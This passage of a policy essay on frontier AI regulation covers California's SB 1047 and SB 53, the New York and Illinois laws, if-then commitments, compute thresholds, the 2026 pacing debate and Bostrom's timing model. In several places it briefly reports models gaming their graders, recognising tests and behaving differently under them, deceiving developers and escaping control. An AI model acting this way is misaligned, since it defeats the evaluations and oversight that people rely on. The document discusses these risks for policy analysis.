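This objection is weaker for results that people can test independently. Claude's methods also worked on tests it had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, Anthropic did not check whether the improvements would persist after extensive further reinforcement learning, the kind of training that made o3 side more with its grader.

Serial depth is a second problem, because extra copies of a model do not help with steps that must follow one another. AI would still shorten each step. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. If ten successive discoveries would take people 20 years, an AI that worked five times as fast would need four. Some steps would speed up less, since researchers may have to wait for a large model to finish training before they can study it.

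There may not be four years available. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The AI systems that could work on alignment would also be making AI more capable, and the company would decide how to divide their time. If the company had only the six months between those dates, and each discovery took nearly five months, it would have time for one of the ten.

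## Regulating frontier AI before the harm is observed

A company that automates its AI research will decide how much of the automated labour goes into safety, unless a law limits its choice. Lawmakers would have to write such a law before anyone had seen the harm it was meant to prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess, so governments may entrench poor measures by acting early or fail to prevent harm by waiting.

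Waiting to regulate AI has option value only if people learn something in the meantime. But Bengio and colleagues found that testing models before release has become harder, because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A government that waits for more evidence from these tests may therefore get less reliable results.

### California's two bills

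In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047, which covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill would give the public a false sense of security.

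The expert report that Newsom then requested, whose history of the internet is disputed, came out in June 2025. It recommended public disclosure, independent testing, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that this emphasis on transparency encouraged Wiener to try again. He put similar ideas into SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

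| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Developer may not release a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Developer explains how it uses outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
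| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53's full duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and what they will do if it could. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Smaller developers above the computing threshold have lighter duties.

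The law gives officials no power to stop a company from training or releasing a model. A company must follow its own framework, but it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The largest fine is less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

Incident reports could supply some of the missing evidence, but the law defines an incident narrowly. A developer has to report the theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, only if someone dies or is injured. The only incident developers must report before any harm occurs is a model deceiving them, outside a test, in a way that clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. The reports are also confidential, though from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised summary each year.

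### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version that drops the ban and closely follows California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for developers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), companies with revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, or face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

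In July 2026, Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company did what it promised in its framework, which readers of the framework cannot do.

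All three laws do more to produce information than to restrict what companies may do. They are fairly safe as early measures because a useless reporting requirement is easier to abolish than a badly designed licensing system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends reporting rules, because the evidence they generate would help researchers study AI's risks. But the laws do little to prevent harm unless someone acts on what the reports reveal. Amodei, whose company supported all three, argued in June 2026 that the risks were now clear enough for binding rules, including tests like those aircraft must pass.

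### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specified measure if a specified warning sign appears. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), and many of the companies' safety frameworks use it. The idea is attractive because people who disagree about whether a danger will arise can still agree on what to do if it does.

Suppose a company fears that its models will learn to carry out cyberattacks that would take an expert 100 hours. It might make this commitment:

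| Part | What the company promises |
|---|---|
| Warning sign | A model succeeds half the time at attacks that take an expert 10 hours |
| Test | Every three months, on isolated copies of real networks |
| Measure | Screen users, monitor their requests and protect the model from theft |
| Deadline | Eight months after the test result, with no new release until the measure is working |

The company sets the warning sign at 10 hours because it needs time to react. A model might pass the 10-hour mark just after one test, so the next test could come three months later. If staff then take a month to confirm the result, the company needs:

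3 + 1 + 8 = 12 months of warning

If the length of attacks that models can carry out doubles every 3.6 months, the rate METR found for other tasks, it will grow about tenfold in a year, from 10 hours to 100.

If the company had written the commitment in early 2025, when METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months, it would have expected only a 3.3-fold increase in a year and put the warning sign at about 30 hours. At today's pace, models would go from 30 hours to 100 in about six months, so the measure would come too late even if the company noticed the sign on the first day.

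Not releasing the model is a useful fallback because it takes no preparation. However, it does not protect against theft of the model, or against mistakes the model makes while the company uses it internally.

Tests can also miss warning signs, especially if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Companies can partly allow for this by acting when they cannot rule out a danger, instead of waiting until they have demonstrated it. Bengio and colleagues report that several did so in 2025, adding safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

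A company can usually change the commitments it makes. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The next month Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, shortly before releasing the first model it applied that standard to. Some revisions are reasonable, since early thresholds are partly guesses, but a company under commercial pressure is badly placed to judge which revisions are reasonable. SB 53 helps a little by making companies explain their changes.

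### How quickly a computing threshold goes out of date

California's threshold of 10^26 operations first appeared in a 2023 executive order by President Biden. Lawmakers like such thresholds because a company can estimate the number of operations before it starts training, but can measure a model's abilities only afterwards.

A fixed computing threshold becomes outdated as the largest training runs grow and as models need less computing to reach the same performance. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the level of the largest models would be about 90 times too low to single them out three years later. Epoch also estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year. After three years at that rate, a company could match a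 model trained with 10^26 operations using fewer than 4 × 10^24, far below the threshold.

In January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model with roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the order's threshold.

SB 53 deals with the first problem by reserving its full duties for companies with large revenues. It also counts computing used in later stages of training, but not computing used to answer questions, which Bengio and colleagues identify as a growing source of improvement. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can adopt them. SB 53 took almost a year from its introduction to its start date, and at Epoch's rate, the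 computing needed for a given performance would fall by about two thirds in that time.

### Building resilience instead

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against drastic early restrictions. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools much more slowly than laboratories improve them. They think governments would therefore have time to respond to problems as they emerge, and should concentrate on resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks it cannot predict.

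Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of fraudulent email. A model asked to write a persuasive message often has no way to determine whether the sender is a marketer or a thief, so restricting the model does little good. Email filters and browsers have access to more of the context and can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that confining powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

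Much of this is sound even if AI advances quickly, because better defences are useful against many kinds of attack. Anthropic (2026), which expects rapid progress, also asked governments to invest in resilience to biological and cyber attacks, as well as to impose new duties on developers. But the case for waiting depends on slow adoption, and a company that uses AI to improve AI does not have to wait for others to adopt it. Resilience also takes time to build. A hospital that needs five years to replace its software will gain little if it starts a year before the attacks begin.

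In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that demanding more evidence can be a way to delay regulation, as it was for tobacco and fossil fuel companies. AI companies also control much of the evidence and can choose what to publish. If governments act only on proven risks, they will neglect the ones that are hard to study. Casper and colleagues therefore want regulation to start by producing evidence, for example through model registration and mandatory documentation.

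A demand for evidence can be sincere, and at TEPCO it was partly reasonable. One sign of sincerity is that the people making the demand support rules that would produce the evidence, and also support a deadline for deciding how to act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor meet at least the first condition, because they also want governments to collect better information about AI's harms. Casper, Kapoor and Narayanan all contributed to the international report that described the dilemma, and their practical proposals overlap more than their forecasts do.

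### The 2026 dispute over pace

In a July 2026 open letter, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and rules that could slow automated AI development if necessary. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives also signed it. The letter had 1,324 signatures by early August (Willison, 2026). The signatories gave competition as the reason for their request, since no company or country wants to slow down alone. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one.

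In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Later that month the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined possible legislation. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists his main proposals as mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, government power to block training or release, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one.

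A wait of 60 to 90 days would interrupt the cycle in which better AI builds better AI. At the recent rate measured by METR, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by about half in 60 days and by about three quarters in 90. Evaluators could test a model thoroughly in that time, but developers probably could not repair a serious fault, so the power to block the next step would matter more than the wait.

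David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. His objection is strong against rules that cover every model, but much weaker against laws like SB 53, which spare small companies most of the burden. Exempting small companies also carries a risk because, as VandeHei and Allen note, people can download and customise small models that have few safeguards.

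Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that the fear of AI was becoming "a panic". He would rather make companies liable for the harm they cause than have officials approve their models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. An advantage of liability is that nobody needs to predict which measures will work. But it deters a company only up to what the company can pay, and money cannot reverse the worst outcomes. Amodei wants both liability and official approval, in a passage quoted favorably by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws than the federal government in most areas.

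Other critics distrust Amodei because of his position in the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether AI companies should regulate themselves, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A speed limit that slowed every company equally would preserve Anthropic's lead, although one that applied only to the most advanced models would help its rivals catch up. These effects on competition are a reason for legislators, rather than the companies, to write the details.

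Many of those details do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a proposal published by OpenAI and found that it covered how state laws would be overridden in much more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on. Developing these takes time, so governments need to start before they decide whether to use them.

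### What delay costs people now alive

Slowing AI also delays whatever good it would do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, tries to measure how much this delay would harm people alive today. He compares superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a fatal disease, where the operation might kill the patient but waiting too long will.

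He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. Superintelligence would either kill everyone at once or cure ageing, which would leave people with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it immediately gives people a longer expected life than never launching it if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

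This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would extend people's remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit is 33%.

People can also wait while safety work reduces the risk. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m1 the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and s the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Expected life is longest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to:

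(m0 − m1) / (m0 + s)

If the risk falls by 10% a year, s is 0.105 and the launch should happen when the risk has fallen to about 19%. After that, people lose more by dying while they wait than they gain from a safer launch. The table gives some of the delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with and without a discount rate on future years of life.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk | Best delay, no discounting | Best delay, 3% discount rate |
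|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | None | None |
| 1% | 50% | None | 29 years |
| 10% | 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 20% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

Discounting usually lengthens the delay here, because the centuries that people might gain count for less. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, discounting can shorten the delay.

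The results depend heavily on the assumed remaining life expectancy of 1,400 years. If it is 60 years instead, and the risk falls by 10% a year, then by the formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, people should therefore wait almost 11 years instead of 8 months.

Bostrom's more detailed models favour moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing before its full release, because researchers learn most when they can study the real system. In one version, safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year for five years, then at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the next year. The best pause is about nine months if the initial risk is 20%, and about 16 months if it is 50%.

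Tests change the best plan from a fixed launch date to a rule that depends on the test results, much like an if-then commitment. In the version of the model where the initial risk is unknown, adding tests raises the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another version, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 because good results allow an earlier launch.

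Bostrom's largest omission is future generations, whom he deliberately leaves out. He notes that his earlier work found even very long delays could be worthwhile for humanity as a whole if they reduced existential risk. A planner who counts future generations therefore cannot use the delays in his current analysis as they stand. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

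Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Developers might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly and more dangerously when it ends. If governments pause too early and nothing seems to come of it, people may refuse to pause again when it would do more good.
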